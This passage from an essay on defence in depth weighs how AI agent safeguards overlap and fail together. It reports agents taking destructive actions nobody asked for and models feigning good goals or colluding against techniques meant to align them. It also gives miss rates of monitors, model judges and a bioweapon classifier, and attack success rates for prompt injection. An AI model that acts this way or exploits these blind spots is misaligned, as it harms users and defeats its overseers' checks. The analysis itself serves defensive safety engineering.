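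The classifier caught about 83% of overeager actions in a sample of only 52 real cases. It missed about nine, and with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The classifier did better on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company, missing 5.7% of them.

Anthropic reports that, on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt them. If the 100 attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about 9.5% of the time, so the model did better than repeated chance alone would suggest. Still, persistence made an attacker 50 to 60 times as likely to succeed. If the agent has no way to access a password, it can't be made to reveal it, however many times an attacker tries.

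Newer models did better in a test that Anthropic commissioned from the evaluation company Trajectory Labs and described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempted attacks succeeded. But only 0.09% of attacks on the same models succeeded with auto mode off, so auto mode's classifier could add very little protection.

### Does each swap cover the same failures?

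A coverage table for Claude Code shows where the three safeguards can replace each other. The table is based on the assumption that the person approving actions reads them carefully and that the sandbox works as designed.

| Failure mode | Careful human approval | Auto mode | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes something outside the project that the user wanted to keep | Stops most cases | Stops about 83% of overeager actions | Stops it |
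| Agent spoils files inside the project | Stops some cases | Does not screen ordinary edits | Limits the loss to the project |
| Hidden instructions make the agent send data out | Stops some cases | Stops most attempts in tests | Stops it unless the destination is allowed |
| User is tricked into giving the agent a thief's instructions to send secrets out | Stops it only if the user notices | Designed to refuse even if the user asks, but can miss attempts | Stops it if secrets and outside addresses are out of reach |

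A sandbox is a good substitute for human approval in the first row and a partial one in the second. A careful reviewer might stop the agent from spoiling the project's files, while the sandbox only keeps the damage from spreading. That may be enough if the programmers can restore earlier versions. But the substitution can also add a new risk. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, originally ran entirely inside a sealed virtual machine, which also kept out the software that companies use to monitor their computers for attacks. An assessor applying the PCI rules would ask what the company had done about that.

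The evidence is better for replacing human approval with auto mode. In a study that Anthropic ran through a research vendor, 1,053 paid testers were each shown one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones. Auto mode missed only six of the 143 commands that the testers caught. This matters because a safeguard with a higher average could still miss the commands that people are good at catching, and then it could not replace them. Using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, a small gain for interrupting someone over every command.

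That result applies to how people review actions when a tool keeps asking for permission. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer looking after a live database. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. However, users chose their own modes and may have used them for different tasks.

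An attentive user also knows what they have agreed to, while the classifier has to guess. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) may not want the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic therefore calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure. When it made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026, it still advised people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

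The case for replacing a sandbox with auto mode is the weakest. The replacement makes sense for someone who cannot use a sandbox and would otherwise run the agent with no checks, since stopping 83% of overeager actions is far better than stopping none. Auto mode also offers some protection in the table's last row. By August 2026, Anthropic had designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets outside, so a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally. The rule targets thefts like the one in the February 2026 exercise, in which an employee unknowingly had Claude send out cloud credentials. But the classifier must still recognize what a command does, while a sandbox that keeps the credentials out of the agent's reach does not depend on recognizing the attempt. In Anthropic's earlier test, the classifier missed 5.7% of the artificial attempts to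 send data out.

### When a substitution is sound

Before giving up a safeguard, an organization should list the failure modes the safeguard stops and check the replacement against each of them, because a replacement that performs well on average may still miss one. If it does, the organization needs to add another safeguard for that failure mode or explicitly decide to accept the risk.

A replacement should be compared with the original safeguard as people actually use it, unless the organization could reasonably get them to use it better. Auto mode easily beats a hurried reviewer, but a hospital can infer little from that about replacing two engineers who check every change to its patient records. The more permanent the possible harm, the stronger the reason to keep both safeguards even when they overlap. That reason is stronger for leaked secrets, which cannot be made private again, than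 for deleted code, which a team can restore from a backup.

The replacement must also add protection. A company that already relies on a login check adds none by counting it again as the replacement for another safeguard. Someone other than the designer should test the new arrangement, and test it again when the system changes. A sandbox that makes approvals unnecessary for an agent with access to one folder may not be enough once the agent can send email.

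The finance director could have met these conditions for a few weeks without any new software. A clerk could have phoned the supplier, on a number already on file, before the agent paid into a new bank account. That call would have guarded against the same deception as the list of approved accounts, and it would probably have stopped the $80,000 payment. It would not have replaced the $5,000 daily limit, which would also have limited the loss from an inflated invoice sent by a supplier whose bank details had not changed.

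## The case that added safeguards can reduce safety

In the examples so far, unnecessary safeguards wasted money but made no one less safe. Critics of defence in depth argue that such safeguards can also cause accidents. Each one is another part that can break or interfere with other parts, and people may behave differently because it is there.

### Safety devices as a source of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed this argument after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal accidents* (Perrow, 1999), he identifies two dangerous properties of systems. Interactive complexity means parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators may not see. Tight coupling means processes run fast and cannot be delayed, and operators cannot isolate a failed part. In a system with both, small failures can combine before anyone understands what is happening.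 Perrow calls the result a normal accident because the system's structure makes it inevitable, even if it is rare.

Safety devices can make a system more complex. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reject Perrow's pessimism but find this part of his argument compelling. They recount the 1966 accident at the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow also cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who called redundant components both the main defence against common-cause failures and the main source of them. Hagen complained that every proposed fix added components and complexity.

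Backups also need a system to manage them. When an airliner's engine fails in flight, an electronic supervisor has to detect the failure, cut the fuel, adjust the rudder and compensate for the lost thrust, as Downer (2009) explains in *When Failure is an Option*. The supervisor can fail too, and backing it up would require another supervisor to manage the pair.

In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, Perrow grants that safety and backup systems help prevent accidents, but maintains that "the complexity of systems outruns all controls". His theory describes the kind of accident a system is prone to, not how often it occurs, so an engineer cannot use it to determine whether a particular backup will prevent more accidents than it causes.

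### Sagan's three mechanisms

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States rushed to post more guards at its nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire in three ways.

An added component can cause a failure that disables all the others, which Sagan calls a common-mode error. He uses jet engines as an illustration, in a passage that Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints. A spare engine can keep an aircraft flying if the others stop, but it is also one more engine that could explode. Suppose that each engine has a 10% chance of failing over some long period and that the aircraft can fly on any one of them. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures are catastrophic, disabling every other engine. With n engines, the chance of losing the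 aircraft is then

1 − (1 − 0.04)ⁿ + 0.06ⁿ.

Suppose each engine on an aircraft has a 4% chance of failing catastrophically and a 6% chance of merely stopping. The aircraft is lost if any engine fails catastrophically or if all of them stop. The risk is 10% with one engine, 8.2% with two and 11.5% with three, so the aircraft is less safe with three engines than with one. If only 1% of engine failures were catastrophic, rather than 40%, three engines would be the safest number. The best number of layers therefore depends on how often they fail together, which has to be measured.

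Adding a guard can reduce safety if the guard is a traitor, just as adding an engine can if the engine explodes. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan describe how India posted extra guards at Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's residence in 1984 after a series of death threats. That October, two of her guards assassinated her. One was newly added, but the other was a long-standing favourite of hers, so she would have been in some danger without the reinforcements.

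Sagan's next mechanism is social shirking, in which people take less care because they expect others to do the work. In August 2007, US Air Force crews mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana. Sagan writes in *On the Brink*, published in The American Scholar, that nobody double-checked the missiles because everyone assumed someone else would. Bunn and Sagan give a similar example from before the 2009 shooting at Fort Hood, an army base in Texas. Two offices of a counterterrorism task force each believed the other was monitoring the future gunman's messages, but neither was.

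The last mechanism is overcompensation, or taking more risks because a system seems safer. Each joint in the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rockets had two rubber seals, called O-rings, so that the second would hold if the first leaked. The day before the 1986 launch, four senior managers at the company that made the boosters wanted to postpone because of the cold. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. But the cold made both rings less resilient, both failed, and the shuttle exploded. The second ring could replace the first if the first failed alone, but the managers had also relied on it to protect against the cold, which affected both. Other accounts emphasize pressure to launch or NASA's gradual acceptance of abnormal risks, so overcompensation may be only part of the explanation.

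In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) adds that dedicated workers bypass safeguards that get in the way of their jobs. They prop locked doors open with waste baskets and write down passwords that are too long to remember.

### One strong argument or many weak ones

Extra layers also make a system harder to reason about. In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, OscarD (2025) argues that they increase the chance of a mistake in the safety case and create interactions that attackers can exploit. An intelligent attacker can look for the weakest point in each layer, so a government's hackers might get through any number of consumer-grade defences with little extra effort. To show that a superhuman AI has the goals its developers intended, OscarD would much prefer one strong argument with easily checked steps to many weaker ones.

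OscarD concedes that such arguments are hard to find and that even a strong one may have an unforeseen flaw. The flaw could matter more than the estimated risk. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is one in a million if an argument is sound, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the chance of disaster is 10%. The overall risk is then about 0.1%, a thousand times the original estimate. A separate safeguard that stopped 90% of disasters, whether or not the argument was sound, would cut the risk to about 0.01%. Refining the argument until the estimate fell to one in a billion would barely change the overall risk.

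One commenter on the essay objected that safety engineers use several barriers because even good ones fail, and that this does not justify building weaker ones. OscarD replied that limited budgets force a choice between a few strong layers and many weaker ones. Both points are reasonable, and a developer can act on both by putting most of its effort into one argument that outsiders can check while keeping a cheap, independent safeguard in case that argument is wrong.

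### How many guards are too many

Sagan's mechanisms are plausible, but their strength is uncertain. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) shows how much the results depend on the assumptions. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard reduces every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn also tried models in which each extra guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current level. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds, assuming guards succeed or fail independently.

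| Number of guards | Each loses 15 points per extra guard | Each loses 15% per extra guard | Each loses 5% per extra guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn considers the collapse at six guards implausible because many facilities around the world employ large guard forces. That is weak evidence, since their managers could be making the mistake that Sagan describes. But Bunn also points out that a larger force, unlike a small one, can require two people to be present for any critical task, and that one traitor matters less among 20 guards than among five. The two-person rule can still fail, as it did in a 2004 robbery that Bunn and Sagan describe. At the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, only two managers working together could open the vault. The thieves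 kidnapped both managers' families and took £26 million.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a growing guard force using Sagan's hypotheses. Common-mode errors made security worse, and shirking aggravated the problem. Overcompensation alone did not make extra guards backfire, but it left the system more vulnerable to common-mode errors. Ghaffarzadegan kept the capacity to control guards fixed as their number grew, so the simulation mainly supports a warning against hiring guards faster than an organization can vet and supervise them. A model built on Sagan's assumptions can't establish how strong these effects are in practice. Bunn suggests measuring them in the mock attacks that US nuclear facilities already stage.

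Bunn and Sagan warn organizations against relying on a single safeguard, citing a study in which testers defeated all 120 types of tamper-indicating seal they tried, in about five minutes on average. They write that genuine defence in depth can make it very difficult for an insider to get past every layer.

### Do drivers cancel out safety rules?

Research on car safety offers evidence about overcompensation. In the 1960s, the US government required new cars to have seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and other safety features (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). The economist Sam Peltzman estimated how many people would have died without the rules and compared this with actual deaths. He recalled in Chicago Booth Review (2016) that his research assistant could not find any benefit. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he concluded that drivers had probably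 responded by taking more risks. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) summarizes his claim as fewer deaths inside cars but more outside them.

Seat belts protect a car's occupants but not the pedestrians it hits. Suppose crashes kill 100 occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and seat belts would save 40% of those occupants. If drivers then become less careful and crash 10% more often, 66 occupants and 22 pedestrians die, for a total of 88 instead of 120. Crashes would have to rise by 50% to bring the total back to 120, and 30 of the dead would then be pedestrians. A safeguard can therefore save lives overall while increasing harm from a failure mode it does not address.

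Later studies mostly found a smaller effect than Peltzman did. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the direct benefits of the devices appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found that the rules had substantially reduced deaths, with little or no sign of offsetting. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) report that most tests had found some offsetting but had relied on aggregate data, which make it hard to tell whether the drivers with safer cars were the ones taking more risks.

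The effect may be larger where people gain more from taking risks. According to *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and safety changes from 1963 to 1973 did not change the estimated number of driver casualties. The drivers responded more strongly to changes that made accidents more survivable. Containment might prompt a similar response, because it also limits harm after something has gone wrong. But racing drivers compete on speed, so we can't infer much from them about ordinary motorists, for whom the evidence favours partial offsetting at most.

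### Too many permission requests

Asking people to approve more actions can make them worse at judging them. Anthropic reports that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. The company noticed this approval fatigue within weeks. The high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, since most requests may deserve approval. But in a later company study, paid testers blocked only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, so inattention is probably part of the explanation.

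Anthropic's sandbox cut permission requests by 84%, so a user who would have seen 100 requests would see 16. If that user has ten minutes a day to review them, the time for each rises from six seconds to about 38. The sandbox could therefore improve human review as well as contain the agent. But the 84% figure only measures interruptions, not whether users read the remaining requests more carefully. Anthropic also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but interrupt the agent more often. Some may have stopped reviewing every step and started watching for signs of trouble.

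The nuclear industry had a similar problem with warnings. Perrow reports that US utilities sent their regulator about 2,000 event reports a year, and that the regulator had no reasonable system for analysing them. Before the Three Mile Island accident, engineers at the company that built the reactor warned colleagues about the operator error that later made the accident worse. The manager who received their memo said afterwards that it was a low priority, and implied that new federal safety standards were taking up his office's time.

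### When isolation blinds a monitor

Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, provides a clearer case of one safeguard weakening another. The agent originally ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, files and running programs, which let it reach only the folders the user had shared. But the virtual machine also limited endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which businesses use to monitor their computers for attacks. The EDR software could detect that a virtual machine was running, but not what the agent was doing inside it.

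As a remedy, Anthropic let administrators retrieve logs of the agent's activity afterward, which the company says is "not the same as live monitoring".

Whether the virtual machine makes a customer safer depends on which failures are most common. Suppose live monitoring, with staff ready to respond, would stop half the harm both inside and outside the shared folder. The virtual machine stops 95% of harm outside the folder and none inside it. The table shows the share of years with harm for two hypothetical companies.

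| Safeguards | Without safeguards: 4% outside the folder, 2% inside | Without safeguards: 2% outside the folder, 4% inside |
|---|---|---|
| Live monitoring only | 3% | 3% |
| Virtual machine that blocks monitoring | 2.2% | 4.1% |
| Virtual machine with working monitoring | 1.1% | 2.05% |

The virtual machine helps the first company even though it blocks monitoring, but it makes the second company less safe. A manager might take the share of harm that each safeguard lets through on its own, multiply the two shares for each failure mode, and expect the figures in the bottom row in both cases. The usual coverage table would also mislead this manager, because it assumes that each safeguard works equally well whatever else the company installs.

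### When another layer helps

Defenders of layered safety reply that these are design faults, which engineers can find and fix. Dulac and colleagues argue that Perrow considered only one way of making systems safer, adding redundancy. Engineers can also remove a hazard, use a less dangerous material or separate parts that might interfere with each other. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes.

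Anthropic's experience partly supports this reply. At first, Cowork was unusable whenever its virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's main control program outside the virtual machine but kept running the agent's code inside it, which made Cowork more reliable with what the company calls minimal security impact. Removing the virtual machine altogether would have given EDR software more visibility, but it would also have exposed files and passwords elsewhere on the computer.

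The reply is weaker when nobody can foresee the interaction. Perrow describes a fire on an oil tanker in the Mississippi, where trained firefighters opened a door and met a series of explosions. They withdrew from that part of the ship, believing the oil was producing explosive gas. The explosions came from three small, nearly empty gas cylinders stored just inside the door. Perrow doubts that a rule against storing cylinders there would have made the ship much safer, since nobody could know where the next fire would start.

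Interference of this kind differs from overlap, which makes a second safeguard less valuable but does not increase risk. A safeguard interferes when it makes another less effective, as Cowork's virtual machine did, and it can also introduce a new hazard, as the zirconium did at Fermi. An added layer lowers total risk when

harm it prevents > protection it takes away from other safeguards + new harm it causes + harm from riskier behaviour.

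Overlap with existing safeguards only reduces the risk a new layer removes, while interference increases the risk it adds. A layer that adds more risk than it removes makes the whole system less safe, however well it does its own job. Organizations can estimate some of these effects by testing the safeguards together and watching how people behave after a change.

The finance director's $5,000 daily limit would probably pass this test, because the bank could enforce it automatically without blocking any other check. Having a clerk approve all 300 of the day's invoices might not pass, because the clerk could soon be approving them without reading them and have no time left to phone a supplier whose bank details had changed.

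## Do safety layers fail independently?

Suppose the finance director had protected payments with two safeguards: a list of approved bank accounts and a rule that a clerk phones the supplier before any large payment. Both rely on the company's supplier records, which hold the account numbers and the phone numbers. If someone has tampered with those records, the list contains the wrong account and the clerk calls the wrong number. The two safeguards address the same failure mode, and each might do well when tested alone, but multiplying their failure rates would overstate the protection because one cause can defeat both.

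### The beta-factor model

The simplest model of common-cause failure adds one number to the product rule. This number, β (beta), is the share of a layer's failures that come from a shared cause and so hit every layer at once. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, calls it the standard treatment of the problem. If each of two layers fails with probability p, then

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

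Here βp is the chance of a shared failure, and the squared term is the chance that both layers fail for separate reasons.

If two layers each fail 1 time in 100 and their failures are independent, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. If 10% of each layer's failures are shared, a common cause makes both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000. The chance that both fail at once from separate causes adds 0.009 × 0.009, or 0.000081. Nearly all of the total, 0.001081, comes from shared failures, and at about 1 in 925 it is almost eleven times the independent figure.

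| Arrangement | Chance that every layer fails |
|---|---|
| Two layers, no shared failures | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two layers, 10% of failures shared | 1 in 925 |
| Three layers, 10% shared | 1 in 999 |
| Two layers, 1% shared | 1 in 5,050 |
| Two layers, each ten times as reliable, 10% shared | 1 in 9,920 |

A third layer barely helps, because the shared cause defeats it too. Without shared failures, it would cut the risk to one in a million. The best result in the table comes from making both layers ten times as reliable, but that result depends on shared failures becoming rarer too. If engineers fix only the faults specific to each layer, shared failures still occur 1 time in 1,000, and the risk can't fall below that.

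In the 1-in-925 case, the correlation between the two layers' failures is about 0.1, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means they always fail together. When failures are rare, even a correlation this weak is enough to make joint failures ten times as common as they would be if the layers failed independently.

The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every layer, whereas a power cut might disable only two of three. It also does not give the value of β, which has to come from failure records or experiments.

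### Hard cases defeat everyone

Layers can also fail together even when they share no part, setting or power supply. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) describes Eckhardt and Lee's explanation of why this happens with computer programs, which is that some inputs are hard for everyone.

Imagine two filters that screen invoices for fraud. Nine in ten fraudulent invoices are crude, and each filter misses 1% of those. One in ten is skilful, and each filter misses 30% of those. Within each group the filters fail independently. Each filter then misses 3.9% of fraudulent invoices overall, so the product rule predicts that 0.15% will get past both. The true figure is 0.91%, six times as high, and nearly all of those invoices are skilful ones. In general,

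P(both miss) = (average miss rate of A × average miss rate of B) + covariance,

where the covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for A tend to be hard for B.

The correlation between failures can also be negative. Suppose one filter misses 1% of forged letterheads and 10% of inflated prices, the other has the reverse miss rates, and the two frauds are equally common. Each filter misses 5.5% overall. The product rule predicts that 0.30% will get past both, but only 0.10% do. Ghanem credits Littlewood and Miller with showing that deliberately different methods can, in principle, fail together less often than independent ones would.

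John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran the best-known experiment on this question in 1986. Some engineers had proposed making software reliable by having separate teams write the same program, running all the versions and taking a majority vote. The expected gain depended on independently written versions failing independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted a version only after it passed 200 tests.

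They then ran all 27 versions on a million test inputs. Six never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 130. On a few inputs, as many as eight versions failed.

Supporters of the voting method, notably at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected that students had written the programs under a loose process with too little testing. They argued that a stricter process would have removed many of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that critics had misrepresented their work. They said they had tested one assumption and found it false for these programs, but had never concluded that multiple versions were useless.

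The critics may have been right that better-run projects share fewer faults. That would reduce the number of joint failures, but it would not show that the remaining failures are independent. Anyone who multiplies the failure rates still needs evidence that they are.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Programmers with similar training tend to make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. AI models have even more in common, since developers train many of them on overlapping text and sometimes build one from another. Ghanem reports that two teams repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment in 2026 with AI coding agents and found substantial common-mode failure. Ghanem also cites Goel and colleagues, who found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. In an analysis of some 331,000 programs from nine models, at least 62% were vulnerable, and the models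 made broadly the same mistakes.

This is relevant to a common arrangement in which one model writes code, another reviews it and a third tests it. Ghanem suspects the three would share blind spots, but notes that nobody has yet measured this across all three roles.

Yang measured something close to it for agents. A company may pass an agent's proposed action through several gates, some using fixed rules and others using language models as judges. Yang tested one rule layer and four model judges on 1,119 sample actions, including 560 that the gates should have blocked. The rule layer consisted of 174 text patterns, and the judges were GPT-5.5 and three Claude models.

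| Pair of gates | Miss rate of each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two model judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

The rule layer and the judge failed together about as often as the product rule predicts, while the two judges failed together almost five times as often. The median correlation between misses was 0.430 across the six pairs of judges and 0.014 across the four pairs of the rule layer with a judge. The correlation was statistically significant for every pair of judges and for none of the pairs with the rule layer. An action counts as missed in these correlations even if the gate passed it to a person for review.

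To make such results easier to read, Yang converts them into a number of equivalent independent layers,

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For the two judges in the table, n is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3. A company that bought both would have two judges but the protection of about one and a third. The rule layer and the judge together come to about 2.1.

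A gate's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to what it added. For each possible set of three judges, Yang looked at the actions all three had missed. The rule layer caught 17 to 28 of them, depending on the set, while the fourth judge caught 0 to 13. An extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught nothing that any set of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of the actions when used alone, still caught two or three that the judges had missed.

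The rules have a smaller advantage if passing an action to a person counts as catching it. Scored that way, the rule layer caught only three more actions than the fourth judge for three of the sets, and one more for the other. This scoring is fair only if someone reviews those actions in time.

A more serious limitation is that the near-zero correlation describes familiar actions better than unfamiliar ones. Of the 560 actions, 473 came from collections that the rule layer's developers had used to tune or extend the rules. On the other 87, the rules missed 52.9%, and the rule-judge pairs were only about midway between full dependence and independence. Yang also did not test an adversary who adapts to the gates, and warns against treating the result as protection from one.

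The study can't establish why the judges fail together. Hard cases accounted for 32% to 62% of the association, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted misses. Similar training might explain some of the rest. A buyer who wants a second judge mainly needs to know how much the judges' failures overlap, but someone trying to reduce the overlap also needs to know its cause. Changing vendors may not help if the overlap comes from training data that all vendors use or from cases that every reader finds ambiguous.

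### Seven alignment techniques compared

Joint tests are harder to run on techniques meant to give AI systems safe goals, because some of these techniques are still mostly theoretical and the failures that matter most involve systems more capable than today's. Dung and Mai therefore filled in their table of seven techniques and seven conditions by reasoning through each combination.

Besides debate and representation engineering, they assessed these techniques:

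- Human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- AI feedback has another model do the rating, guided by written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker supervisor to teach a stronger model.
- Iterated amplification has a person divide a hard task among weaker AIs, and then trains stronger AIs on the combined work.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but pursue no goals of its own.

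Arranged by condition, their table looks like this:

| Condition | Techniques it may defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't pay the cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Systems learn early to feign good goals | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
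| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow training sets off broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is no easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training fails to carry over safely | All except Scientist AI | |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are inexpensive methods that share five weaknesses and add little to one another. Adding representation engineering would remove three of those weaknesses but leave early deception and dangerous generalization.

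Iterated amplification and Scientist AI have few weaknesses, but both are expensive. Adding a cheap technique can't make up for that the way one filter catches what another misses. If developers refuse to pay for Scientist AI, they have only the cheap technique, with all its gaps. They also can't assume that any two techniques will work together. Dung and Mai think human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training and representation engineering are easy to combine, but Scientist AI would need a different kind of training.

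Some entries in the table conflict with the reasoning in the text. The table marks iterated amplification as not prone to early deception or collusion, but according to the text, AIs working on separate subtasks may be prone to both. The table also lists the effect of extreme abilities on Scientist AI as unclear, while the text describes them as a failure mode. These conflicts affect which pairs of techniques look promising. For example, iterated amplification and representation engineering share only dangerous generalization as a weakness in the table, but they also share early deception if the text is right.

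Even a consistent table of this kind could not give a value for β, because it treats a 1% chance of failure the same as a 90% chance. Two techniques that are both open to deception also may not be fooled by the same system, so a shared weakness does not prove that they would fail together. Dung and Mai call for experiments to follow up their analysis. Until someone runs them, the table is most useful for choosing which pairs of techniques to test.

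### One setting that switched off two safeguards

An accident at Anthropic shows how safeguards can share a cause of failure that lies outside them. The company uses classifiers to block answers that might help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed a long gap in that protection, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes it in detail.

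Anthropic first released models with these classifiers in May 2025. Until April 2026, the classifiers blocked nothing on the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. Traffic from those platforms carried a flag meant only for internal use. The flag turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have brought suspect exchanges to reviewers. Staff could find those exchanges later only by searching the raw transcripts.

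Roughly 50,000 people had this access and produced about 133 million exchanges. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations, not only rate a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and Anthropic found that many of those vendors could not reliably have screened out people seeking such weapons. It judged that someone with that aim could probably have got a job at one of the vendors before April 2026.

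An organization may have good reasons to turn off blocking for some users, such as staff who test how a model handles dangerous questions. Logging would then be a natural compensating control, since reviewers could still look for misuse afterwards. Here, the same setting turned off both blocking and logging, so the two safeguards always failed together on contractor traffic, however reliable each was elsewhere. The lack of log entries may help explain why the failure lasted eleven months.

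After discovering the gap, Anthropic had its Claude Sonnet 5 model read every message people sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from exercises in which contractors deliberately tested the models' limits. Staff read all of the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the contractor exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

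Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That conclusion is reasonable, but the review had limits. Staff would not have seen a harmful conversation that Sonnet 5 failed to flag. Finding nothing in 30 random transcripts is compatible with a problem in up to about one in ten of the rest. Short conversations are also less reassuring than they seem. The blogger thezvi (2026) argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that even one exchange could help someone who lacks only a single piece of knowledge.

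Anthropic concluded more broadly that there was now an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Thezvi thinks this is the right concern, and would suspect that anyone who claimed to have beaten the classifiers had avoided them rather than defeated them. Anthropic also raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from very low to low, because its earlier report had overlooked the contractor platforms.

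### What would show that two layers are independent

Separate teams, suppliers and budgets are weak evidence that safety layers fail independently. Ghanem points out that IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking software, defines independence in technical, managerial and financial terms. Two companies could meet all three conditions while using the same AI model. Human reviewers can also lose their independence if they read the model's verdict before forming a view, which makes them more likely to repeat its mistakes.

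Better evidence comes from running both layers on the same cases and comparing how often they fail together with what the product rule predicts. A practical way is to give one layer the cases that the other has missed. Suppose each layer misses 1% of cases. If they fail independently, the second should miss about 1 of every 100 cases that the first missed. If 10% of failures are shared, it should miss about 11. Finding 100 misses takes about 10,000 cases, but the second layer, which may be a costly model or a busy engineer, has to examine only those 100.

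The result of a test for independent failure holds only for the kinds of cases tested, as Yang's results on unfamiliar actions show, and only for the versions tested. In Yang's measurements, the vendor's service used a different model version from the one requested for 50 of one judge's 112 batches. An organization therefore has to repeat the test when its models, rules or users change. If it expects attackers, the test has to include people who try to defeat both layers together.

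Running more of these cases would not have exposed Anthropic's gap if the company had run them only on traffic without the flag. To find that kind of cause, engineers have to list the settings, accounts, data sources and power supplies that each layer needs, change them one at a time, and see which layers stop working. They also have to test every route users take to reach the system. Anthropic could have sent a harmless message, designed to trigger the classifiers, through the contractor platforms each week. The system would have answered the first one instead of blocking it, and the log would have had no entry for it.

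## Do access checks and sandbox settings contain what gets inside?

In March 2019 an intruder copied personal data on about 106 million people from the American bank Capital One. The bank kept the data in Amazon's cloud, where programs as well as people have accounts. According to the FBI's criminal complaint, a misconfigured firewall let the intruder obtain the credentials of a program's account. The credentials were genuine, so Amazon's access checks accepted them, and the intruder used them to list more than 700 folders and copy data from some. Capital One told the FBI that this account did not normally list folders, so the account had a permission its job did not require.

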